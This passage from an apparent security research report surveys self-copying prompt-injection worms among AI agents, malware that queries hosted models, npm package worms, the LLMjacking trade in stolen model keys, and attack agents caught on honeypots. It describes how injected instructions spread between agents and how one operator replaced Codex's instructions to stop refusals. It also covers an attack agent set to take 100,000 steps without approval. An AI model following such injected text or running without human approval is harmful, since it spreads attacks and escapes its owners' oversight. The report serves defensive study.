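Zha and Wang prove that a worm cannot complete its cycle under these rules. The software blocks the read at *t*₂ if the text comes back through a file, and blocks the action at *t*₃ if the text comes directly from outside. This guarantee is stronger than any written warning because it doesn't depend on the model recognising a malicious instruction. It requires the software to intercept every relevant read and action, keep its labels across restarts, start from a clean state, and never let the model clear a label itself.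 An agent with direct access to its owner's files could bypass the interception, and Zha and Wang say that such systems would need further enforcement.

They tried the defence on one of the three frameworks. It blocked all their attacks, and they report that normal work continued, but they have not published measurements of how much it slows an agent down. Its effect on usefulness may be a harder problem than any slowdown. An assistant that answers email has to read a stranger's words and then send a message, and the defence interrupts that sequence. Someone would have to approve each reply, and OpenClaw's users have already shown little patience for approvals.

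### How far the laboratory results carry over

All the infected agents in these studies belonged to the researchers. In the first AgentWorm tests, the agents ran on a single computer and communicated through a simulated group chat with no other conversation in it. The attacking agent had up to three attempts per trial, each with up to four conversational turns. Zhang and colleagues expect a real worm to spread more slowly and fail more often, because a busy chat would give the model other messages to process, people might notice an odd request to change a configuration, and some platforms would shorten or filter the message.

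The choice of model could matter even more. AgentWorm was about twice as successful with the most vulnerable of its five models as with the least vulnerable. Its tests of defences used MiniMax M2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5, all from Chinese developers, so the results don't show how the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google would respond.

OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack its other models and used the successful attacks to train later ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT‑Red* (2026) that its earlier models are highly vulnerable to these attacks.

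In June 2026, while training GPT-5.6, OpenAI searched for injections that copy themselves and found some. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) describes the examples OpenAI published in September. In the simplest, a hidden instruction in an email caused the assistant to reply in the wrong language and include the instruction in its reply. In a more complicated one, an agent followed a trail of messages in Slack, a workplace chat service, that led it away from the user's task until it forwarded the malicious message. The email attack worked on a model based on GPT-5.4-mini and the Slack attack on GPT-5.5, so newer models than those of 2024 are also vulnerable to self-copying instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agents' actions were all simulated and that OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulation.

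OpenAI now trains future models on self-copying injections and expects those models to resist them better. There is some reason to believe this, since The Hacker News (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a test of direct prompt injections. The test is OpenAI's own and doesn't measure worms specifically, but a sixfold improvement in four months is substantial.

Training may not be enough to stop a worm. An outbreak grows if each infected agent infects more than one other on average. That average is roughly the number of agents an infected agent reaches, multiplied by the chance of infecting each one. As a hypothetical example, if training cut AgentWorm's success rate from 63% to about 10%, the worm would die out among agents that each reach five others, but it could still grow in group chats with dozens of agents.

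Different kinds of agents can also sustain an outbreak by infecting each other. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives an invented example with two kinds of agent, neither of which could sustain the worm on its own. Because each kind also infects the other, each infection leads to an average of 1.092 new ones, and the worm keeps spreading. Isolating the agents and preventing the instructions from persisting reduces this average to 0.381. A company that moves most of its agents to a more resistant model might therefore still be vulnerable to an outbreak if those agents can exchange messages with the rest.

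Human approval slows a worm down, but it stops one only if the person can see what is wrong. *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* (Joos, August 2026) reports a demonstration by Håkon Måløy against Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Måløy hid instructions from readers in a Word document, but Copilot could still read them. When someone used the document as a source for a new one, Copilot copied the instructions across. The worm would probably spread slowly because it can't move until a person reuses an infected file. But that person has no visible reason to refuse, unlike a Morris II victim whose draft ended with a list of private information.

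### The search for a real outbreak

*Compositional Threat Analysis* separates laboratory demonstrations from confirmed incidents. By 5 August 2026, several parts of an agent outbreak had happened separately outside the lab, including worms that spread through software packages and malicious content that persisted in an agent's stored state. The review found no public case of its full scenario, in which dormant instructions reach many agents and later trigger destruction together. A simple prompt worm would need much less than that, so this finding alone doesn't rule one out.

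Security Arsenal, writing about an experiment in which malicious instructions spread among six simulated agents, said it knew of no confirmed campaign that used the method. OpenAI said in September that it had seen no sign of self-copying injections in real security incidents or anywhere else outside its training environments. OpenAI can see a lot of agent traffic, so its statement carries some weight, but the statement covers only what the company looked for and recognised. A worm that only added a sentence to outgoing emails might go unnoticed for some time.

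There may not be enough agents yet for a worm to spread widely. The security practitioner Daniel Miessler argues in *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm* that attackers could be preparing lists of targets and waiting until most people have an AI reading their email and texts. He offers no evidence that anyone is doing this, but he is right that the number of agents matters. If only one in ten of a victim's correspondents has an assistant that reads incoming mail, a worm has a tenth as many chances to spread as it would if they all did. The share of people with such assistants is likely to rise.

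### What a provider would see

Since an infected agent's calls come from a paying customer's account, the provider has to look for the worm in the text. A request includes the message the agent has just read, and the model's response includes the copy the agent is about to send. A provider could compare the two, as the Virtual Donkey does. It could also look for the same unusual passage leaving one customer's agent and arriving at another's, which no individual owner can see. None of these studies tested such a system on a provider's traffic. A working system would have to account for people routinely quoting and forwarding messages, and for models rewording what they pass on. If the agents use models from different companies, each provider would see only part of the chain.

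The best time to intervene is probably before the agent first accepts the instructions. They are still in a stranger's message or on a web page then, and a well-trained model may refuse them, as some did in the AgentWorm tests. Once the agent has accepted them, they look like part of the owner's configuration. Training can make refusal more likely for every customer who uses the new model, and no one has to install a patch.

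If the provider finds a worm, it can block the malicious passage and warn the owners of infected agents, but it can't clean the configuration files on their machines. Two of AgentWorm's three routes depend on a web page or a marketplace package, so the provider may also need the host to take that page or package down. Infected agents that rely on it would then have nothing to pass on.

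## Has real malware called hosted models?

Malware has used hosted models in at least two real attacks. The LameHug malware called one during a campaign against Ukrainian officials in July 2025. A month later, attackers who had tampered with a popular programming tool used their victims' AI coding assistants to look for passwords. Security companies have described several other programs that call hosted models, but most of these programs look like experiments. Worms have also spread through the public registries where programmers get code, but they used fixed code to do it. As of December 2026, no public case shows malware copying itself from machine to machine with a hosted model directing it.

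### LameHug

CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, identified the LameHug campaign on 10 July 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands* reports that the attackers posed as a ministry representative in emails to executive government bodies. The attachment looked like a document but contained a program. According to Security Affairs' *LameHug*, the attackers sent the emails from a compromised account and ran their infrastructure on legitimate platforms they had broken into.

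LameHug is the same malware as PromptSteal, the program in which SentinelOne found 284 Hugging Face keys. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) explains that the malware posed as an image generator. While the victim followed the steps to make a picture, the program sent requests in the background to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model hosted by Hugging Face. It requested Windows commands to collect information about the computer and its network, and to copy the user's documents into one folder. The program ran the commands the model returned without checking them, then sent the results to the attackers' server.

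LameHug's requests to the model were fixed text inside the program, and nothing in Google's description suggests that the model received the results or chose the next step, so LameHug was not an agent. The attackers probably gained a file with no recognisable malicious commands in it, and some variation in the commands from one run to the next.

Using Hugging Face kept the malware small and meant the attackers didn't have to run a server for the model. They could have run Qwen themselves, since anyone can download it, but at two bytes per parameter its weights take up about 64 gigabytes, far too much to email to an official's computer. Google thinks the keys were probably stolen, which fits SentinelOne's finding that they came from an old leak.

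CERT-UA linked the campaign, with only moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russia's special services. Later accounts omit that qualification. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack methods, attributes the malware to APT28 and calls it the first known to build AI directly into its attack. Google makes the narrower and safer claim that this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in live operations, which allows for older programs that nobody is known to have used.

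LameHug did not spread by itself, so the attackers had to email it to each victim. They evidently thought it was worth keeping, because Google found newer samples that were harder to analyse and that communicated with the attackers in a different way.

### Programs that call Gemini

PROMPTFLUX comes closer to a worm, because it tries to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders. Google found it in early June 2025, disguised as an installer. It contains an API key for Gemini and instructions for the model to rewrite the program's source code. Antivirus software often recognises malware by matching it against known patterns, so a program that keeps changing its code is harder to catch. One version was designed to rewrite itself completely every hour.

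The program has code for spreading and for calling a hosted model, but both are limited so far. In samples that Google Threat Intelligence Group examined, the author had switched off the self-rewriting function and limited the number of calls to Gemini. Google concluded that, in its current state, the program could not compromise a device or network. The program can copy itself to a shared folder, but Google describes no way for the copy to start on the next computer, so someone would presumably have to open it.

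PROMPTFLUX used Gemini to disguise itself, but not to choose where to spread. If Google cancelled the malware's API key, PROMPTFLUX would stop changing its appearance, but the existing version could presumably still copy itself.

Rewriting can also break the malware. Each new version has to preserve the key, the instructions and everything else the program needs. If one rewrite in 100 broke something essential, fewer than one in five copies would still work after a week of hourly rewrites. AgentWorm had a similar problem when models reworded its instructions.

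The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes HONESTCUE, malware that downloads and starts other malware. HONESTCUE gets part of the code for this by sending Gemini a fixed request for a short program. It then compiles and runs the answer in memory, so this stage leaves no file on the disk for antivirus software to scan.

Little in the request would justify a refusal, because legitimate installers also download and run files. Google acknowledges that the request would not look malicious without its context. To recognise the attack, a provider would need to know which program sent the request and how the answer was used. Google thinks the author was one person or a small group still testing the idea, partly because a single user had submitted all the samples to VirusTotal.

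The most agent-like of these programs is PromptSpy, which the security company ESET (2026) found on Android. It mainly gives attackers remote control of a phone. It uses Gemini to pin its app in the list of recent apps, so that the owner can't easily close it by swiping it away. The steps for pinning an app differ between phones, so a fixed script would fail on many of them. Instead, PromptSpy sends Gemini a description of what is on the screen, receives an instruction to tap or swipe somewhere, carries it out and repeats.

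Analysts disagree somewhat about how flexible the program is. ESET wrote that the model and prompt were built in and could not be changed. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that the program adds the goal separately from the main prompt, and infers that the developers meant to use it for other tasks too.

Google also found that PromptSpy's operators can send it new Gemini keys through their control server. Cancelling its first key would cut off its access to Gemini only until the operators sent another, so defenders would also have to block the control server. SentinelOne describes model-calling malware as brittle, but that description fits programs with a single built-in key better than it fits PromptSpy.

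It is unclear whether PromptSpy has had any victims. A dedicated website distributed it under a name that suggests an Argentine bank, which looks like preparation for a real campaign. But ESET had not seen it on any of its customers' devices and thought it might be a proof of concept.

Google disabled accounts and other assets connected with PROMPTFLUX and PromptSpy. This is some evidence that a provider can act against malware that calls its models, but it doesn't show that a provider can stop an attack in progress, because neither program had confirmed victims.

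ClosedQuorum, which makes its decisions by a vote among commercial models, gives models more control than any of these do, but it has no confirmed victims either.

### Samples without attacks

Most evidence about malware that calls models comes from files people uploaded to VirusTotal. Criminals upload files there to see whether antivirus programs detect them, but so do researchers and companies testing their own defences. A sample therefore proves that somebody wrote the program, but often not that a criminal wrote it or used it in an attack.

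SentinelOne found MalTerminal by searching files for API keys and for text written as instructions to a model, using a small language model to judge whether the instructions were malicious. The Hacker News (2025) reports that MalTerminal is a Windows program that has GPT-4 write either ransomware or a reverse shell (code that gives an attacker a command line on the victim's computer). It calls a web address that OpenAI deprecated in early November 2023, so its author probably wrote it before then, which may make it the oldest known malware of this kind. SentinelOne found no sign that anyone had deployed it, and it may have been a demonstration or a tool for authorised security testing.

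The old address also shows that malware can lose access to its model even if no one acts against it. Providers regularly retire models and the addresses that serve them, and a program written for a retired model or address stops working even if its key is still valid. PROMPTFLUX's author planned for this by having it request the latest stable release of its Gemini model.

ESET (2025) announced PromptLock in August 2025 as the first known AI-powered ransomware, after finding Windows and Linux versions on VirusTotal. It used built-in prompts to have a model write scripts that would search a victim's files, steal some and encrypt them. ESET had not seen it in any attack and thought it was probably a proof of concept or unfinished work.

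It was a research prototype from New York University. Doctoral candidate Md Raz and his colleagues built it, under the name "Ransomware 3.0", to demonstrate that a model could carry out a complete attack, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. ESET corrected its account within days, but still considers it the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

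PromptLock did not depend on a provider either. It used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b through the model-serving program Ollama. According to ESET, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine, an attacker would not need to put this multi-gigabyte model on the victim's machine, because the malware could connect to a server that the attacker had set up with the model loaded. OpenAI would never receive those requests and would have no key to cancel, so defenders would have to block the connection or get the server taken down.

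Rubrik Zero Labs' *The Evolving Threat Landscape* predicts that well-funded state attackers will host their own models in this way. It also predicts that some malware authors will call models from their control servers instead of from the infected machine. A provider would still receive those requests, but an analyst who captured the malware would no longer find an API key inside it.

### How many have reached victims

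Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt to measure this. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 samples with some connection to AI and found that only 12 had appeared on its customers' computers. The others were mostly research code, files companies had used to test their defences, and ordinary malware with an AI product's name attached.

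According to Unit 42's descriptions, none of the 12 called a model while running. Most were versions of FunkSec, a ransomware program that researchers think was partly written with AI. The most widespread was a fake recipe app that turned up at more than 50 organisations. It installed an ordinary backdoor, and Palo Alto's software blocked it.

The study provides little evidence about 2026, though. Its data from customers' computers runs from December 2024 to June 2025, ending just before the LameHug campaign. Unit 42 published the study more than a year later. The data also covers only one company's customers.

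Rubrik gives a much larger number, more than 1,000 malicious files on VirusTotal that call model APIs. This is evidence that many people are trying the idea, although one author testing small changes can produce dozens of files.

A program may call a model without acting on the answer. daily.dev summarises another Unit 42 analysis, of malware that asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for the names of ways to avoid detection, logged them and never tried any. Akamai found malware whose control server had a web address like a model API's, although the messages did not follow the format a real model API requires. An investigator who looked only at the address could mistake an attacker's ordinary commands for calls to a model.

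### Worms in the package registries

Programmers usually build software partly from packages they download from public registries such as npm, which serves JavaScript developers. Installing a package can run a script on the programmer's machine, and anyone with a maintainer's access token can publish a new version of the package. A series of attacks that began in August 2025 used both features. People often discuss these attacks together, though only some used AI and only some were worms.

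The first, known as s1ngularity, involved Nx, a popular tool for building software. Attackers published malicious versions of Nx that stole access tokens from any developer who installed them. The malicious script also instructed AI coding tools it found on the machine to search for more secrets, and it sent what it stole to public GitHub repositories. Google Threat Intelligence Group tracks the malware as QUIETVAULT and lists it as active in real operations.

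These coding tools normally run on hosted models through the developer's own account, so the attackers needed no API key. The provider would have seen a paying customer's assistant searching that customer's files, which such tools do every day. Cancelling the customer's access could have stopped this search, but the script also stole tokens without AI. The malware did not publish itself in other packages, so it was not a worm.

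Shai-Hulud, which appeared the following month, was a worm. It used stolen npm tokens to publish infected versions of other packages a victim maintained. When another developer installed one of these, the process started again. The worm reached hundreds of packages, and a second wave in November was larger.

The npm worm Shai-Hulud did not call a model to spread. Each victim's token let it list packages to infect and publish the infected versions. Every target worked the same way, so fixed code was enough. AI providers could not have stopped it, but the npm registry could, by removing the infected packages and cancelling the tokens.

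In February 2026, the software-security company Socket described SANDWORM_MODE, a worm in the style of Shai-Hulud that also collected API keys for several model providers. It added a malicious tool to the settings of AI coding assistants, with hidden instructions to gather the user's secrets. Another component was meant to rewrite the worm's code using a model on the local machine, but the worm's author had left it switched off.

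SANDWORM_MODE is probably the closest case to a worm that used hosted models, since the victims' assistants may well have used them. But the assistants only helped it steal. The worm spread using stolen credentials and ordinary code, and it could have kept spreading even if every AI provider had blocked it.

In March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP compromised several widely used software projects, including LiteLLM, a gateway that connects programs to many model providers. Google Threat Intelligence Group says TeamPCP planted a program that stole credentials, and made money from the stolen credentials through partnerships with ransomware and extortion gangs. Google warns that the attack may have exposed many organisations' AI keys, but doesn't describe the malware as using a model.

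### The cases compared

The table compares the main cases on the three requirements of a self-propagating agent. "None reported" means the published findings describe no such ability.

| Case | Own way onto the next machine | How it starts there | Model access during the attack | Real victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LameHug | None; attackers sent emails | Victim opens the attachment | Qwen on Hugging Face, probably with stolen keys | Yes, it was part of a live campaign |
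| PROMPTFLUX | Copies itself to removable and shared drives | Someone would presumably have to open it | Gemini, with a built-in key | None known |
| HONESTCUE | None reported | None reported | Gemini | None known |
| PromptSpy | None; distributed from a website | Victim installs the app | Gemini, with replaceable keys | None confirmed |
| ClosedQuorum | None reported | None reported | Up to four commercial models | None confirmed |
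| MalTerminal | None reported | None reported | GPT-4, with a built-in key | None known |
| PromptLock | None reported | None reported | Open-weight model, with no provider | None; it was a research prototype |
| Nx ("s1ngularity") | None; attackers published the package | Install script | Victims' own AI coding tools | Yes |
| Shai-Hulud | Publishes infected packages with stolen tokens | Install script | None | Yes |
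| SANDWORM_MODE | Spreads with stolen credentials | Install script | Victims' coding assistants, to steal secrets only | Packages were live on npm |

None of the malware in the table spreads itself and uses a hosted model to decide how. PROMPTFLUX tried to copy itself and called a hosted model, but the model only changed the malware's appearance. PromptSpy and ClosedQuorum let models choose actions, but neither is known to spread. The attack agent that Symantec reported in October 2026 also relies on other people's models for its reasoning, but no published account describes it as a worm.

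News coverage can give a different impression. *AI Worms* (Mousicos, 2026) introduces AI worms as a new threat that Anthropic identified, but Anthropic's warning came from research into what small models could do. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) describes the Toronto prototype, which ran its own model in a laboratory.

We only know about cases that somebody caught, analysed and chose to publish. A large worm outbreak would probably have come to light. A small one inside a single company might not have, especially if investigators didn't notice its model calls among the company's normal AI traffic.

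### What a remote model costs the malware

Malware that calls a remote model can't reach it if the infected machine is offline or its network blocks AI services. The malware's connection to the model is also a clue for defenders, though a weak one amid legitimate AI traffic.

Each call to a hosted model adds a delay. This hardly mattered for LameHug, which made few calls, but it slows an agent that makes decisions constantly. Guan and colleagues' agent can use five calls for a single action, so at three seconds per call it would wait 15 seconds per action. Worms with fixed code can be far faster. In 2003, Slammer infected most of the vulnerable machines on the internet in about ten minutes. A worm that has to call a model would give defenders more time, although it could still spread faster than many companies install patches.

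The model may also refuse, misinterpret the request or write a command that fails. LameHug couldn't detect a bad command because it ran everything the model returned. PromptSpy can recover from some mistakes because it sends Gemini the new state of the screen after each step, but this requires more calls.

Finally, the malware has to get a working API key and keep it secret. It can receive keys from a control server instead of storing them all in its code, but then it depends on both the server and the model.

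### What it gains

By calling a hosted model, malware can use a much larger model than it could carry. It can also produce slightly different code each time it runs. SentinelOne argues that this defeats traditional signatures, which match known pieces of code. But Unit 42 says AI does not help malware evade detection, because security software can still recognise what the program does.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Newly generated code may get past a scanner that looks for familiar patterns, but ransomware still has to encrypt files, and a program that watches for mass encryption can catch it. Unit 42's evidence is also weaker for malware that generates code during an attack, because the samples it found on customers' machines apparently did not do this.

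A model is most useful when the next step depends on what the malware finds. PromptSpy needs to work on phones with different menus, and ESET researcher Lukáš Štefanko thinks Gemini lets it adapt to almost any device or layout. LameHug and HONESTCUE sent the same requests every time, so their developers could have saved the answers in the malware instead of calling a model. Wiz made the same argument about the incidents it reviewed.

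This may be why the worms that have caused real damage didn't use a model. On npm, every victim's account works the same way, and calling a model would have added delay and another point of failure. A worm that had to break into many different kinds of machine would benefit more from one.

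## Stolen keys and exposed model servers

Many attackers use someone else's access to a model to avoid bans and bills. Since at least 2024, criminals have been stealing API keys and cloud accounts to use models for free or resell the access. In 2026, researchers caught several operators trying to run attack agents on servers that looked as if their owners had left them open. A provider can cancel a stolen key once it knows about the theft, but an exposed server that runs its own model stays available until someone closes it.

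### How attackers get access

Clark recalls that Sysdig coined the word LLMjacking in May 2024 for the use of stolen cloud credentials to run models at the victim's expense. Cloud platforms such as Microsoft's and Amazon's sell access to models alongside storage and computing power, so a thief who can log in to a cloud account may be able to use its models too. According to Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024), the first attackers used models that the victim's account had already enabled. Within months, others were trying to enable more models, so even a company that had never used AI could be billed for it.

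Other attackers look for API keys. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* describes how they search published code and other files, where developers often leave keys by mistake. Some distribute software that collects login details. The Next Web's *A popular OpenAI Codex tool with 29,000 weekly downloads* reports that an add-on for OpenAI's coding agent stole developers' login tokens for a month. Package worms such as SANDWORM_MODE also collected model keys.

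Infostealers, malware that copies saved login data from a computer, are another source of stolen credentials. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* looks at session tokens, the data that keeps a user logged in to a website. A thief who copies one can often use the account without entering a password. Criminals sell the stolen data in bundles on forums and messaging platforms.

An attacker can use an exposed server without stealing credentials, just by finding it and sending it a request. Ollama has no password protection of its own. It normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but owners often change that setting and make the server reachable from the whole internet. LiteLLM, the gateway program that TeamPCP compromised, accepts any key until its owner sets one, according to Zenity Labs.

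An intruder who breaks into one AI system can also gain access to others. The security company Sekoia set up a decoy of Flowise, a platform for building agents, and an intruder stole the credentials on it and tried to misuse its agent. Infosecurity Magazine wrote in a headline on 19 October 2026 that a breach of OpenCode "could affect" OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which does not confirm that anyone stole keys to their models.

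### The resale market

Some people steal model access for their own use, and others sell it. In 2024, Sysdig found that the buyers included people whom providers had banned and organisations in countries under sanctions. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes a "relay market" that sells access to American models at a steep discount, using stolen keys and bulk-registered accounts.

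Resellers often put a reverse proxy between their customers and the stolen keys. The proxy is a server that adds a key to each customer's request, forwards the request to the provider and returns the answer, so the customer never sees the key. If the provider cancels a key, the proxy can switch to another, and the customer may not notice. Clark writes that such proxies were handling billions of stolen tokens by 2025. *LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026), also for Sysdig, describes the trade as an established black market.

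In December 2024, Microsoft sued one of these businesses, which it calls Storm-2139, in a US federal court. It had discovered that July that people were using stolen keys to Azure OpenAI, its service for running OpenAI's models. The group had collected keys that Microsoft customers had accidentally made public. Some members wrote software for using the keys and getting around the service's safeguards, others sold access, and the buyers made prohibited images, including sexual images of celebrities. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

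If Microsoft had only cancelled the keys it knew about, the sellers could have switched to others. Seizing the website hurt the sellers more, because their customers depended on it. But about five months passed between discovery and the lawsuit. That delay may be acceptable against a business that expects to operate for years, but a worm could finish spreading in that time.

A later business dealt in exposed servers as well as keys. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes it as the first LLMjacking campaign to be traced to a named operator and to sell access through a commercial marketplace. Their company, Pillar Security, ran a honeypot that imitated exposed AI systems and recorded 35,000 attack sessions in 40 days between December 2025 and January 2026. According to Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*, a scanner found open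 servers, a validator checked that they worked, and the marketplace sold access to models from more than 30 providers.

The 35,000 sessions came from several groups, so they don't measure how much access Bizarre Bazaar stole. By the end of January, 60% of the attack traffic came from a separate campaign looking for servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools and data. An exposed MCP server may let an intruder read a company's files, query its databases or run commands. Such a server would be more useful to a self-propagating agent as a way onto the next machine than as a source of model reasoning.

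Smaller sellers advertise on criminal forums. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes two who offered access to several companies' models. Both were new to the forums, but other members soon vouched for them. Buyers may not know which models they are using. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports on Xanthorox, a toolkit sold as a custom-built AI for hacking. Google found that it ran on public models, including Gemini, through stolen API keys, so providers could interrupt it by cancelling the keys.

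### Who pays, and who can cut the access off

The victims' bills can be large. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) mentions a software architect who received a $25,000 bill for use he had not authorised, and an organisation that lost nearly $1 million before it stopped the fraud. In 2024, Sysdig estimated that a thief could run up as much as $46,000 a day on one victim's account. At that rate, charges would reach $25,000 in about 13 hours and $1 million in about three weeks.

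The table lists the main sources of access, with what an attacker may still have after someone cuts off the first one.

| Source of access | Who pays | Who can cut it off | What the attacker may still have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen API key | The key's owner | The owner or the provider, by cancelling the key | Other stolen keys |
| Compromised cloud account | The account's owner | The owner or the cloud platform, by locking the intruder out | New keys that the intruder created in the account |
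| Stolen login session | The account's owner | The owner or the provider, by ending the session | An infostealer on the owner's computer that can copy the next session |
| Exposed gateway to hosted models | The gateway's owner | The owner, by closing the gateway, or the provider, by cancelling the gateway's key | Any other models behind the same gateway |
| Exposed server with its own model | The server's owner, in electricity and computing time | The owner, or the company that connects the server to the internet | Other exposed servers |
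| Resold access | The reseller's customers pay the reseller, and the victims pay the providers | Providers, by cancelling keys, or a court, by shutting down the reseller | The reseller's remaining keys, or another reseller |

Cancelling access to a gateway or a cloud account can also disrupt the victim's legitimate work. If a company sends all its requests through one gateway key, a provider that cancels the key cuts off every employee and product that uses it. The gateway's owner can instead close it to outsiders and leave it open to staff.

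### What the Moltbook leak exposed

Leaked "API keys" don't always give access to models. In early 2026, for example, Wiz found that a misconfigured database let anyone read the keys of about 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, along with email addresses and private messages. The site's operators fixed the problem within hours of hearing about it.

Those 1.5 million keys were for the Moltbook site. Anyone who had one could post and send messages as the agent it belonged to, but could not use it to call a model at OpenAI or Anthropic. Far fewer than 1.5 million people were affected, because about 17,000 owners had registered all the agents. Wiz also found some OpenAI keys that agents had shared in private messages. OpenAI could cancel those keys, but only Moltbook could replace the ones for its site.

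A leak of site keys could help a prompt worm start even if the attacker gained no model keys from it. Agents read Moltbook posts, so an attacker with the site keys could have posted malicious instructions under many agents' names at once. Any agent that obeyed would have used its owner's model access to do so.

### How many servers are exposed

In the most widely quoted count, SentinelOne and the internet-scanning company Censys found about 175,000 exposed model servers in more than 130 countries. The count covers only servers running Ollama and includes every one seen over 293 days, many of which were online only briefly. A core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the observed activity.

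The smaller number is probably the better estimate of how many servers an attacker could use on a given day. It is still far more than one attacker needs, because an agent uses one model at a time. Closing 90% of the core would leave about 2,300 servers. The count leaves out gateways such as LiteLLM, whose models may be much better than anything an Ollama server can run.

People who scan the internet find these servers quickly. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes a decoy that appeared in Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, within three hours. An hour later, it began receiving requests about what its models could do. Lenhard's 14 decoys, which Vectoral set up in late October 2026, received their first malicious request within five hours.

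Most of this traffic comes from people cataloging exposed servers. Vectoral's decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks. About three-quarters of the requests were queries about which models or software versions a server had, and only about 6% of the addresses, or roughly 700, sent a request for a model to generate anything. The decoy that Kaspersky describes received more than 113,000 requests in a month, and 23% of them related to AI. Enterprise Security Tech, a trade publication, reports a systematic census of exposed servers among 91,000 sessions that another decoy recorded between October 2025 and January 2026.

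These figures measure interest in exposed servers and are a poor guide to how many attacks run on them. But a list of working servers is useful to an attacker who loses access to their current one, and several groups now appear to keep such lists.

Some people who use an exposed server may not know that it is exposed. OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap* reports that someone added a researcher's decoy server to a service that offered free access to models. The decoy then received a real coding session, including the programmer's file contents, session history and list of tools. A criminal running such a server could have read all of this and sent back harmful instructions for the programmer's agent to carry out. Free or resold access therefore puts its users at risk, including any attackers who use it.

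### From resale to attack

In 2026, researchers began to find requests from attack agents in the traffic to their decoys. Zenity Labs reports three separate operators. It gives the period as March to May 2026, but dates all three cases to 19 and 20 March.

The most serious one used Strix, a well-known agent for testing whether a network can be broken into. The operator sent it to one of Zenity's decoys, told it to work through at least 2,000 steps without asking permission, and gave it a real target, an established French auction site. Repeated commands to try again suggest that a person was supervising. Zenity blocked the attempt before the agent could do anything to the site.

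A second operator connected a decoy to HexStrike AI, a free program that gives a model more than 150 hacking tools, but named no target. The third used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and replaced its normal instructions with ones meant to stop the model from refusing. Zenity thinks this operator wanted help reverse-engineering websites' code. The messages in the 18 requests were only tests such as "hello", but the agent also sent the name of a GitHub account that probably belonged to the operator.

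The Strix case shows roughly how much money stolen access can save. An agent resends its instructions with every call, and the Strix prompt was 140,000 characters long, or roughly 35,000 tokens. Over 2,000 steps, that is 70 million tokens, which would cost $210 at a hypothetical price of $3 per million, and 100,000 steps would cost about $10,500. Providers' discounts for repeated text would lower these amounts, while the growing record of the agent's work would raise them. A criminal with one valuable target could easily pay $210, but someone attacking thousands of ordinary machines would have good reason to look for a free model.

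In June, Sysdig observed a more capable tool on an exposed Ollama server that it could monitor. The tool used the model at each stage of an attack, to identify the programs running on a target, match them to known flaws, write code to exploit them and search captured files for passwords. In one version, the model could only propose attacks, and a separate program checked whether they had worked, so the tool didn't have to rely on the model's reports of success.

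Unlike the operators Zenity caught, this one used the server for sustained work. The first session lasted about eight and a half hours, and three more sessions two days later totaled six and a half hours. Clark saw the developer add stages and rewrite old ones during the first day. The tool sent the model well over a hundred requests to find passwords in files.

But every target was on a private network, and some were in an address range used by HackTheBox, a service where people practise hacking legally. The instructions called the work authorised, though attackers often write that to keep a model from refusing. Clark could not rule out that the developer was a legitimate tester. Using a stranger's server would still be theft, but the case would then be weak evidence about what criminals do.

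A month earlier, Sysdig had seen a real intrusion in which an agent got from a single software flaw to a victim's internal database in four steps. The model ran somewhere else, so Sysdig could observe what the agent did but not the model that directed it. In the June case, the model was visible but there was no real victim. No one has yet published a case that traces an agent from a stolen model to a successful break-in.

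### The agent that Symantec caught

On 21 October 2026, Symantec reported something closer to such a case. That summer, an operator sent an agent's complete instructions to a Symantec honeypot that posed as an unprotected AI service. The instructions described about 74 tools for finding targets across the internet, breaking into common web software, stealing databases and passwords, and managing a botnet. A setting the operators called "Skynet" let the agent take up to 100,000 steps without a person's approval.

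The 100,000 steps are a limit in the instructions, and Symantec did not observe the agent taking that many. If each step took three seconds, the full run would last about three and a half days, and the operator would need a working model throughout. The coverage also mentions more than 127,000 requests, which is the total the honeypot received from outside while it was running. Markovic writes that most of these were scans for models and configuration files or attempts to use stolen API keys.

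The honeypot took the place of the model, which in this design only decides what to do. The tool's own modules carry out the scanning, break-ins and mining against separate victims, as Poireault explains. The honeypot ran none of the tools, so Symantec learned what the agent was supposed to do but not what it achieved with other models.

Antipov (2026), in *Один приказ, 100 тысяч действий*, a Russian account of the case, reports that the captured record included three earlier attempts to examine a legal training platform, and that the agent found nothing it could use. No one has confirmed that the agent broke into a real target.

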